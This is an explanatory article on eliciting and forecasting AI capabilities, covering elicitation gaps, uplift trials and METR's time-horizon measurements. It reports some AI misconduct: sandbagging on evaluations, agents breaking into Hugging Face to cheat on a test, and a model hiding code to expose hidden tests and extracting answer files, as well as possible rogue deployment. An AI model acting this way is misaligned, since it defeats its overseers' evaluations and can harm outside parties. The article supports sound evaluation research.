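# Eliciting and predicting AI capabilities before training: general goal-achieving ability, long-term planning, hacking and social manipulation

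## What capability, elicitation and prediction mean, and why developers want answers before training

Predicting AI capabilities before training means estimating what a planned AI model will be able to do. The developer of a general-purpose model, one that writes text and code and operates computers, decides in advance how large the model will be, what data it will learn from and how much training compute (the number of arithmetic operations in training) to use. The developer does not choose each of the model's abilities, which result from training. Developers have often failed to foresee these abilities, as Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) observed in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, an early and influential proposal for testing models for dangerous abilities.

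A prediction therefore has to be based on other models. Some come from previous training runs, and others are small experimental models that the developer trains before the large one. Researchers test these models, look for a pattern in the results and extend it to the planned model. The prediction can be wrong because the tests may miss some of what the existing models can do, or because the pattern may not hold for the planned model.

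### Capability, propensity and score

A capability is what a system can do when it is set up well and tries, while a propensity is what it tends to do when left to choose. A model that can write working malware but refuses every request for it has the capability but not the propensity.

Shevlane and colleagues built their proposal on this split. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities test whether a model could cause extreme harm, and "alignment evaluations" test whether it would be inclined to. The distinction matters because propensities are easier to change than capabilities. Someone with a copy of a model can train away its refusals, as *Our Research Agenda* from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) points out, but the underlying ability remains. Shevlane and colleagues therefore proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme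 harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues the wrong goals. Under that rule, a developer who wants early warning has to forecast capabilities first.

A test of an agent (a model that plans and acts over many steps with little human oversight) often measures some capability and some propensity. Shevlane and colleagues wanted to know both how effectively a model can pursue a goal, which is a capability, and whether it is more goal-directed than its developer intended, which is a propensity.

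A test score differs from both properties because it records only what a model did on particular questions, under particular instructions, on a particular day. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, had been in use for many months before researchers showed that it did significantly better when prompted to write out its reasoning step by step. The model had not changed, so every earlier score on such problems had been too low. Refusals also hide ability. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, cites a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after its release. This is one reason Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, want companies to test models both before and after adding safeguards.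 They found that most companies reported only one of the two.

A third cause of low scores is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on an evaluation. UK AISI plans to test for several versions. In one, the model detects that it is being evaluated and does worse. In another, the model misbehaves only when it sees evidence that the date is too late for a pre-release test.

Scores can also be too high. If test questions leak into the training data, a model may do well on them and fail on new ones. Song and colleagues warn that tests may have weak validity in three senses: they may reward skill at taking tests, their results may not carry over to real use, or they may fail to capture an abstract concept such as deception. For safety, a score that is too low is the more serious error, because it can lead a developer to treat a dangerous model as safe, while one that is too high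 leads to unnecessary caution.

### Elicitation, and why forecasts depend on it

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full capability. UK AISI says it uses better prompts, specialised tools such as those for analysing compiled programs, different agent designs, and further training. Much of this work goes into the scaffold, the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and the score it would reach with better elicitation.

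The institute holds that frontier systems often fail to show their full abilities without targeted work of this kind, so that governments and developers risk underestimating them. Its cyber team found that quick automated tests often miss the ceiling of what a model can do, and it now also has security and AI specialists probe models by hand, which comes closer to what a skilled attacker would do. Companies accept the principle, at least on paper: METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts full elicitation among the elements that their policies share. (METR is a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities.)

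Elicitation gives only a lower bound on a model's capability, because no finite search can prove that a better prompt or scaffold does not exist. Song and colleagues concede that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. Evaluators can add a safety margin to the measured score to allow for capability that the model may already have undetected or may gain later. METR (2024) suggested adding one because the developer may improve the model before the next round of tests, and so may reckless or malicious outsiders, particularly if they have stolen it.

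The elicitation gap carries straight over into forecasts. Write $S(C)$ for the measured score of a model trained with compute $C$, $A(C)$ for the score that the best elicitation would reach, and $g(C)$ for the gap between them, so that

$$S(C) = A(C) - g(C).$$

A trend fitted to $S$ predicts future values of $S$. If the gap is the same for every model, the forecast has the right slope but is too low throughout. If the gap widens as models grow, the slope is also too shallow. For example, suppose three models, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before, score 10, 20 and 30 per cent when researchers simply ask them the questions, but would score 20, 35 and 50 per cent with good tools and prompts. A straight line through the lower scores predicts 40 per cent for the next model, while a line through the higher scores predicts 65 per cent.

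This error is hard to catch because the forecast can look right. If the developer tests the fourth model just as carelessly, it will score about 40 per cent, as predicted, and nobody will find out that it can score 65 per cent until somebody else tries harder. Uneven effort causes a different problem. If researchers tested old models with crude prompts and new ones with a polished scaffold, the trend mixes progress in models with progress in elicitation, and nobody can tell from the curve how much of the rise came from compute.

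### What a developer can know at each stage

Developers make a model in stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text from a very large amount of writing. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. The model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can run it. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outcomes), turns the base model into an assistant or agent. Employees then use it within the company, often before the public gets access.

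| Stage | What the developer can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before pretraining | Forecasts from earlier models and small experimental ones | Some abilities appear only at larger scale |
| During pretraining | Results of tests on unfinished versions, at intervals | Ability is still changing, and most elicitation work lies ahead |
| After pretraining | Results of probing the base model with prompts or brief extra training | Post-training may add or draw out much more |
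| After post-training | Direct tests with tools and scaffolds, with and without safeguards | Elicitation gaps, sandbagging and lack of time |
| Internal use | Observations of real work inside the company | Harm can already occur |
| After release | Users' discoveries, incident reports | Withdrawal may come too late |

Further down the table, the evidence improves but developers have less room to act on it. Shevlane and colleagues recommended testing at every stage, partly because tests at the end of development may reveal little about the base model, especially if the developer has trained the finished model to behave safely. Anyone who stole the base model would have a version without that safety training.

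"Prediction" can also mean forecasting what an existing model can do. UK AISI wants to predict the capabilities of new models before it *evaluates* them, by combining what it knows about a model with past test results. This is easier than predicting capabilities before pretraining, because the model already exists and AISI can correct a wrong forecast by running the tests.

### Why the finished model can be too late

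Many company policies centre on testing shortly before release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that this treats models too much like ordinary products. Cars can be crash-tested just before they go on sale because an unsold car harms no one. A powerful model can harm the public before release, because outsiders may steal the weights, employees may secretly misuse the model, or AI agents working inside the company may pursue goals that nobody gave them. Testing after internal use has begun does nothing to prevent employee misuse or agents pursuing their own goals, and testing at any point does little to prevent theft.

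Developers want answers before training because training is harder to undo than deployment. A company can withdraw a model from the public or stop using it internally, and the associated risk ends. However, METR points out that once the weights exist, somebody can steal them, even if the company never trains or runs the model again. Deleting the weights would presumably help, but a company that has just spent a lot of money on training has a strong reason to keep them.

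There is now some evidence of danger from agents inside companies, which in 2025 was largely an argument about the future. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the agents they used internally. METR concluded that these agents "plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal 'rogue deployment'" (*Progress Report*, 2026), meaning a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge. A plausible ability to start something small is still far from a catastrophe. But testing can also be hazardous. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as OpenAI and METR both later reported.

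Protection also takes time to build. Shevlane and colleagues listed what a developer of dangerous models might need, including simulated attacks on its whole infrastructure, tight limits on the model's network access, two-person approval for changes to the systems that train and serve the model, and a way to shut off the model's actions quickly. A company can hardly put all this in place in the days between a worrying test result and the next theft attempt. METR therefore wants developers to secure their weights before they develop more powerful models, and to avoid building models that their safeguards cannot handle. Both require developers to forecast a model's capabilities before they build it.

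There is also little time for testing at the end of development. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model. At least 20 are often necessary, according to a standard that several evaluators have adopted.

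A forecast made before training also leaves the developer cheaper options, such as changing the data or the training tasks, training a smaller model or delaying the run. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a proposal for safety standards, likewise suggested that predictions could let developers avoid models with certain dangerous capabilities.

Song and colleagues repeat what the International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma": measures against a risk that has not yet appeared may prove unnecessary or ineffective, while waiting for clear evidence may leave society unprepared. A false alarm can lead a developer to give up a useful model. METR considers pre-release tests likely necessary but insufficient on their own. The case for forecasting is strongest for the few training runs that might produce a model worth stealing or an agent that its own developer could not contain. A large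 part of the forecast's purpose is to identify those runs.

### The abilities that call for advance warning

Lists of such abilities have changed less than the models have. Shevlane and colleagues named nine in 2023. Hacking, which they called cyber-offence, covers finding weaknesses in systems, writing code to exploit them and evading detection once inside. They listed deception (constructing a believable lie), persuasion (changing someone's mind) and political strategy as separate skills. The other five are acquiring weapons, long-horizon planning, developing other AI systems, situational awareness (a model knowing that it is a model and whether it is being tested) and self-proliferation (the ability to escape, earn money, rent computers and run more copies of itself).

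Their definition of long-horizon planning requires a model to make plans with many interdependent steps in many domains, adapt them to obstacles or adversaries, and do this in novel settings without relying heavily on trial and error.

In October 2023, OpenAI set up its Preparedness team to "track, evaluate, forecast and protect against" catastrophic risks. It chose a shorter list of risks: persuasion tailored to individuals; cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and autonomous replication. It invited the public to submit risks it might have missed, and roughly 70 per cent of entrants stressed that OpenAI's models could make malicious actors more persuasive.

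In 2025 Song and colleagues still wanted researchers to draw out and assess knowledge useful for cyberattacks and weapons, along with psychological manipulation, AI research and autonomy. They described forecasting research as including predicting progress in AI capabilities and modelling AI's future effects on society. For the risk of loss of control, they named abilities to assess and forecast: autonomous action and planning, evading oversight, persuasion, gaining money and computing resources, hacking, and AI research. Much of this repeats the 2023 list, regrouped around what a system would need to escape human control.

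Some entries on the list, such as weapons acquisition, belong to a particular threat model, which describes who could cause which harm, by which steps, and where AI would help. Planning, by contrast, is useful for almost any goal, harmless or not. Shevlane and colleagues left other generally useful skills, such as browsing the internet and understanding text, off their list, though they granted that these might matter too. They expected the worst scenarios to combine several abilities, and they noted that a user, a hired worker or another AI system can sometimes supply an ability the model lacks.

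## Measuring general ability or the steps of a specific threat

A developer that wants early warning of the abilities listed above can test for them in two ways. It can measure how well models do across a wide range of tasks and treat the result as a sign of how dangerous they might be. Or it can start from one threat model, work out what an attacker would have to do, and test whether a model can carry out those steps or help someone else do so.

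### The case for general tests

METR's 2024 protocol for testing autonomous agents measures general ability. Its tasks would take a skilled person between a minute and 256 hours, and include quick research questions and building a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). The protocol combines the results into one number, an early version of the time horizon (the length of task a model can complete). METR wanted a single continuous score so that developers could fit trends to it and see how far a model was from a danger threshold.

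Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, combines 41 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into its Epoch Capabilities Index. Most models have been tested on only some of the benchmarks, so Epoch estimates the benchmarks' relative difficulty from models tested on several. The index can measure progress for longer than any single benchmark, because models eventually score near the maximum on each one.

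General tests can also warn of harms that nobody foresaw. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they were looking for information that would help them cheat on their evaluation, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. A threat model about malicious users would not have covered this, but a rising score on long computer tasks would have given at least some warning that agents could do it.

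A general score is only loosely related to any particular harm. METR acknowledges that its protocol would miss a model that cannot do general computer work by itself but has superhuman skill in a narrow science, or gives advice that lets many more people try to engineer a pandemic.

### Splitting a threat into steps

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) describes how to build a threat-specific test. The evaluator first identifies the decision the test will inform, then the threat model, the capabilities the threat requires, and the level at which each capability becomes dangerous. In the paper's running example, the decision is whether to allow deployment of a system that might enable software developers without security expertise to attack critical infrastructure.

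*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) adds a way to choose the danger level. It describes each threat by an actor, a means of causing harm and a target, then uses proxy tasks as safe stand-ins for the steps of the attack. The developer has to show that the AI system does not let the actor perform these tasks as well as a more skilled class of actor could, for example that an amateur with the system does not match a professional without it.

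The choice of step matters a great deal. Suppose an attack has $n$ steps, and the attacker succeeds at step $i$ with probability $p_i$ after completing the earlier ones. The chance of completing the attack is

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n.$$

If the attack's three steps succeed with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.01, the whole attack succeeds 0.72 per cent of the time. A model that makes the first step certain raises this only to 0.8 per cent, while one that raises the last step's probability to 0.1 raises it to 7.2 per cent. Testing a model on the first step would therefore give almost no information about the danger.

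Which step limits an attack depends on the attacker. CSIS compares an attacker's existing skills, money and equipment to the lower part of a ladder, and AI may add rungs above it. In August 2026, for instance, researchers reported using AI models to design genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. The work needed experts, specially trained models and a laboratory, so it is more relevant to estimating what a well-equipped group could do than what a novice could.

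Threat-specific tests address a harm directly, but they cover only the routes somebody has thought of. They also take a lot of work, since each new threat needs its own analysis and tasks.

### What a failed or passed test proves

Developers have mostly used threat-specific tests to argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous. Let $H$ mean that a model can bring about the harm, $N$ that it can do a step which every route to the harm requires, and $T$ that it can pass an easier version of that step. Then

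$$H \Rightarrow N \Rightarrow T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{not } T \Rightarrow \text{not } H.$$

If a model fails an easier version of a step needed to cause a harm, evaluators can argue that it cannot cause that harm. This argument fails if attackers can avoid the step, if the test is harder than the real step, or if the model failed only because the evaluators elicited its abilities poorly.

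*Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to structured arguments that an AI system is safe, lists what a developer would have to show. The model must fail the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning (further training) on them, and fine-tuning must reliably draw out the ability. The model must also stay incapable as people modify it during deployment. Finally, the team that looked for routes to harm must be about as good at finding them as the users and the AI systems. That last condition is the hardest to check because nobody can list the routes the team missed.

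*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) notes that many safety arguments also assume evaluators will see precursors of a dangerous capability before the capability itself. Forecasts depend on this assumption too, because if an ability had no precursors in smaller models, forecasters would have no trend to extend.

Low general scores can also help rule out serious risk. METR judged that a model scoring below one hour on its protocol was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe, even if the developer then scaled it up fourfold. METR called this bound very conservative, and it does not apply to models that score above an hour.

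Passing a test proves much less, since $T$ does not imply $H$. A model may do well on the proxy and still be useless at some other step. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that even if a study showed AI helping people with real laboratory work, critics could still credibly dispute whether AI could teach a layperson to make a bioweapon. When models pass their tests, companies make harder ones, and the same dispute arises over those.

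Easy proxy tests therefore become less useful for ruling out a threat as models improve. Once a model passes one, the developer can no longer use it to rule out the threat, but still has no proof of danger, and has to move to tests that are more expensive and closer to the harm itself. This has already happened in biology. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had rapidly reached the ceiling of the public benchmarks that companies reported most often. Anthropic had by then concluded that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" (ASL-3 is a level in its safety policy that calls for stricter protections), though it had not shown that the danger was present. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks no longer distinguish between models. The tasks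 that still do are hard, and recent gains are concentrated in hard tasks that the researchers think are relevant to real risks.

### How far the scores agree

If all abilities rose together, the choice between general and specific tests would hardly matter, because either could stand in for the other. There is good evidence that many of them do. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 base models on standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. They then used principal component analysis, which looks for a few weighted sums of the scores that capture as much as possible of the variation between models. In their notation, the error of model $m$ on benchmark $i$ is roughly

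$$B_{i,m} \approx \gamma_i^{\top} S_m,$$

where $S_m$ is a short list of numbers describing the model and $\gamma_i$ records how much each number matters for that benchmark. The first component alone explained nearly 80 per cent of the variance, and the first three explained about 97 per cent. The first was close to an average of all the benchmarks, so Ruan and colleagues called it general capability.

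The first component explains less of the variance on newer tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that it captured about half the variance on benchmarks created since 2023. Models that scored high on a second, barely significant component were good at agentic tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Most were Anthropic's Claude models, hence the title.

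Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. It also warns that comparing models released years apart inflates such figures, because a 2025 model beats a 2019 model at almost anything. Similarly, Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in a large set of benchmark results appeared to be a stand-in for model size. On this reading, the 80 per cent partly reflects the mix of small and large models in the sample and does not show that a single ability underlies every task.

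Epoch describes two possible explanations for the common component. Models may have one underlying ability that improves everything, or they may have many separate abilities that developers improve at the same time because customers want them all. Both explanations would produce much the same benchmark scores. If models have one underlying ability, a forecast of general ability would carry over to hacking or virology, but if they have many, it would carry over only while developers kept training for those skills at the same relative rate. Epoch takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the second explanation.

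Scores for hazardous knowledge closely follow general ability, as *Safetywashing* (2024) found for WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons. But knowledge is only one part of a threat. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models on hazardous knowledge, resistance to persistent misuse attempts, and how usable their harmful answers were. The correlations between these measures were only about 0.33 to 0.56. Some of this disagreement is expected, because resistance to misuse is closer to a propensity than a capability.

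### Uplift trials

An uplift trial measures what people can achieve with an AI system that they could not achieve with the tools they already had. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend comparing people working alone with ordinary tools, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. They define the uplift ratio as

$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with AI}}{\text{performance of people without AI}}.$$

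A ratio of 1 means no uplift. If people without AI always fail and some with AI succeed, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the system has given people a new capability.

The most demanding public trial so far took place in a physical laboratory. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in.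 They received a goal for each task but no protocol, and had to choose their own materials from an inventory. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Nine successes were too few to estimate AI's effect precisely. The data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

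Other results leaned towards a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55.3 per cent of the others ($P = 0.059$), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step. A model fitted to all five tasks estimated the effect on a typical task at 1.42 times, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

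Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted completion rates of 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without, both far above the actual rates. They clearly underestimated how hard the work was for novices. But their predicted ratio of 2.25 falls inside the trial's interval, so it is unclear whether they also misjudged how much AI would help.

AI helped novices much more on written tasks than in the laboratory trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices worked on biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). CSIS reports a similar finding from UK AISI, in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. Correct written answers are evidently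 a poor proxy for success in the laboratory. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because much of the skill is easier to learn by watching.

Neither kind of trial gives an upper limit on uplift. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the models working alone often beat the novices who used them, so the novices were not using the models' full abilities. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. People with more practice, or agents that need less guidance, could do better. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

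### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

Trials like these take months, and by the time the results are out there are newer models. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose to predict uplift with a regression on benchmark scores:

$$U \sim \beta_1 BM_1 + \beta_2 BM_2 + \dots + \beta_n BM_n.$$

Here $BM_1$ to $BM_n$ are a model's scores on $n$ benchmarks, and the coefficients $\beta_1$ to $\beta_n$, estimated from past trials, weight each score. Different threats would need different benchmarks, which might include graduate-level exams for biology, or programming and exploit-writing tests for hacking. Developers would then run a new human trial only as a spot check or when the predicted uplift crossed a threshold.

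There is too little data to fit this well. Of the nine earlier evaluations that Vaccaro and colleagues list, five report a ratio, and those used different tasks. Results can differ even for the same model. When Anthropic asked people to draft plans for acquiring bioweapons, the trial in its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a ratio of 2.1, but a later trial of that model gave 1.5. Anthropic's tests on reconstructing a virus are more encouraging, with the ratio rising from 1.32 to 1.82 to 1.97 over three successively stronger models. But three points are not enough to estimate several coefficients, and the common component makes the problem worse, because a regression cannot separate the effects of benchmarks that all rise together.

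For a model that does not exist yet, the developer would also have to forecast the benchmark scores that go into the formula, so the errors from both steps would add up. For now, the approach seems more useful for deciding which models need a trial than for replacing trials.

### Using both kinds of test

General and threat-specific tests fit together if the developer treats the general score as a first estimate. Write $G_m$ for the general score of model $m$ and $T_m$ for its score on a threat-specific test. Then

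$$T_m = a + bG_m + r_m,$$

where $a$ and $b$ come from earlier models and $r_m$ is the amount by which this model departs from the usual relation. A forecast of $G_m$ gives a forecast of $T_m$, and the spread of past values of $r_m$ shows how wrong it might be. METR hoped to go further and replace its single overall score with separate ones for abilities such as social engineering and software development.

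The developer can then save expensive tests for the cases where they add the most. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* argues for benchmarks over laboratory trials largely because benchmarks are cheap and easy to repeat. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says human trials are most useful when other tests leave it unclear how much a model would help an attacker. It also says developers cannot run evaluations constantly, so they leave a safety margin, measured in months or in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods).

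The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) weighs together knowledge tests, agentic tasks, refusals and a human uplift study. It concludes that the model does not materially add to the biological-weapons capability already available from models with public weights. This conclusion covers only added risk, so it could hold even if the public models were themselves dangerous.

The general trend is least reliable for a model with unusual training data. If a developer plans to add a large collection of virology papers, $r_m$ for biology could be much larger than for any earlier model. The developer could detect this before the main run by training small experimental models on the same mixture, but only if it gives them the biology tests as well as the general ones.

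## Long tasks and long-term planning

Several of the dangers listed earlier, such as a model copying itself onto rented computers, require the model to pursue one goal through a long series of steps. It might fail at planning, by choosing a bad course of action, or at endurance, by losing track or making a mistake while carrying out a good one. METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of performance on long tasks, does not separate these two kinds of failure.

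### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure and gives results for new models.

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check the result. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses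 experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

To test the model, METR's staff then choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small development set. Next, they run the agent six times on each task in a larger test set, with a limit on time and tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated and check whether it had enough tokens.

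Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and lies between 0 and 1, to the successes and failures. If $t$ is the human time for a task, the curve can be written as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}},$$

where $h$ and $\beta$ are the two numbers that METR estimates for each model. When $t = h$ the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so $h$ is the 50 per cent horizon. The slope $\beta$ describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 0.8:

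$$t_{80} = h \times 2^{-\ln 4 / \beta}.$$

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 289 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes. These imply a $\beta$ of about 0.41, so each doubling of task length cut the odds of success by about a third.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in that time. Someone who knows the project would often be faster, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent can do half of everything a professional does in two hours. Horizons also vary greatly between fields, including within computer work, where researchers have measured separate horizons for hacking.

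### The trend since 2019

METR (2026) published revised estimates in January 2026, called Time Horizon 1.1, which used 228 tasks instead of 170. The table shows some of these estimates, along with a later one for Claude Opus 4.6 that Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
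| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

To estimate the trend, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the release date. If the doubling time is $D$ days, a model released $d$ days after a reference model with horizon $H_0$ has an expected horizon of

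$$H(d) = H_0 \times 2^{d/D}.$$

METR found that time horizons have doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, every 130.8 days since 2023 and every 88.6 days since 2024. A forecast depends heavily on which period is used. Extrapolating at these rates from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes gives about 19, 37 and 93 hours one year later.

The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. For models released since 2023, the older set gave a doubling time of 165 days and the new one gave 131, even though the two sets shared many tasks and were used on mostly the same models. GPT-5's estimate was 55 per cent higher with the new set. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It also changed the software that runs the tests. This made less difference overall, but GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under the old system, probably because its scaffold suited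 them.

### Why the newest horizons are unreliable

A fitted curve locates the 50 per cent point well if the model passes many shorter tasks and fails many longer ones. The strongest models now pass nearly all the tasks, which leaves few failures for estimating where the curve falls. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the set nearly saturated. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

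Because there are so few long tasks, small statistical choices can also change the result. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values in a fitted curve, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. The original penalty was probably too strong, which would have made the curve too flat. For a model that passes most tasks, a flatter curve falls to a 50 per cent success rate at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon is too long.

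The human times are also uncertain. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with that uncertainty included, which widened the confidence intervals by 14 per cent. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. This makes sense because multiplying all human times by the same factor moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope.

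An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger professionals. If so, long tasks would take a typical professional longer than METR estimated, and METR would be underestimating the growth.

METR (2026) detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model it evaluated in June 2026, than in any public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

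eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reported that the model's horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. A third treatment gave 71 hours. The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than a year of progress even at the fastest of METR's three doubling times.

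None of these values is clearly the model's true capability. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly, but METR did not observe whether it could. Counting it as success gives credit for finding an exploit, which is a real and possibly dangerous ability but not the one the task was meant to test. Cheating also partly reflects a model's propensities, and METR believes the prompts in a scaffold can change how often it happens. A trend in such scores could therefore rise or fall because models became more or less inclined to cheat.

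METR has since moved towards other tests. Its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used five difficult tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget (METR, 2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) provided a broader update. It included an updated time-horizon chart with much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarised a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially.

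### Horizons on real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. The agent gets a clear goal and does not have to deal with colleagues, and a program scores the result. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents succeeded at the company's own research tasks. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for serving models.

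By these figures, agents failed more than half of tasks that took a few hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated an 80 per cent horizon of about 16 minutes from OpenAI's data, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and about nine minutes from similar data at Google. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80 per cent horizon of four hours. Part of the difference could arise because the companies' researchers know their projects, so they finish the same task faster than METR's contractors would. Naam cites an estimate that this could account for a factor of up to ten, which is too small to explain the whole difference. The exact ratio means little, because the comparison involves different models and different ways of judging success. But a developer who forecasts an agent's performance on real projects from METR's horizons alone is likely to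 be too optimistic.

### Endurance and the reliability of each step

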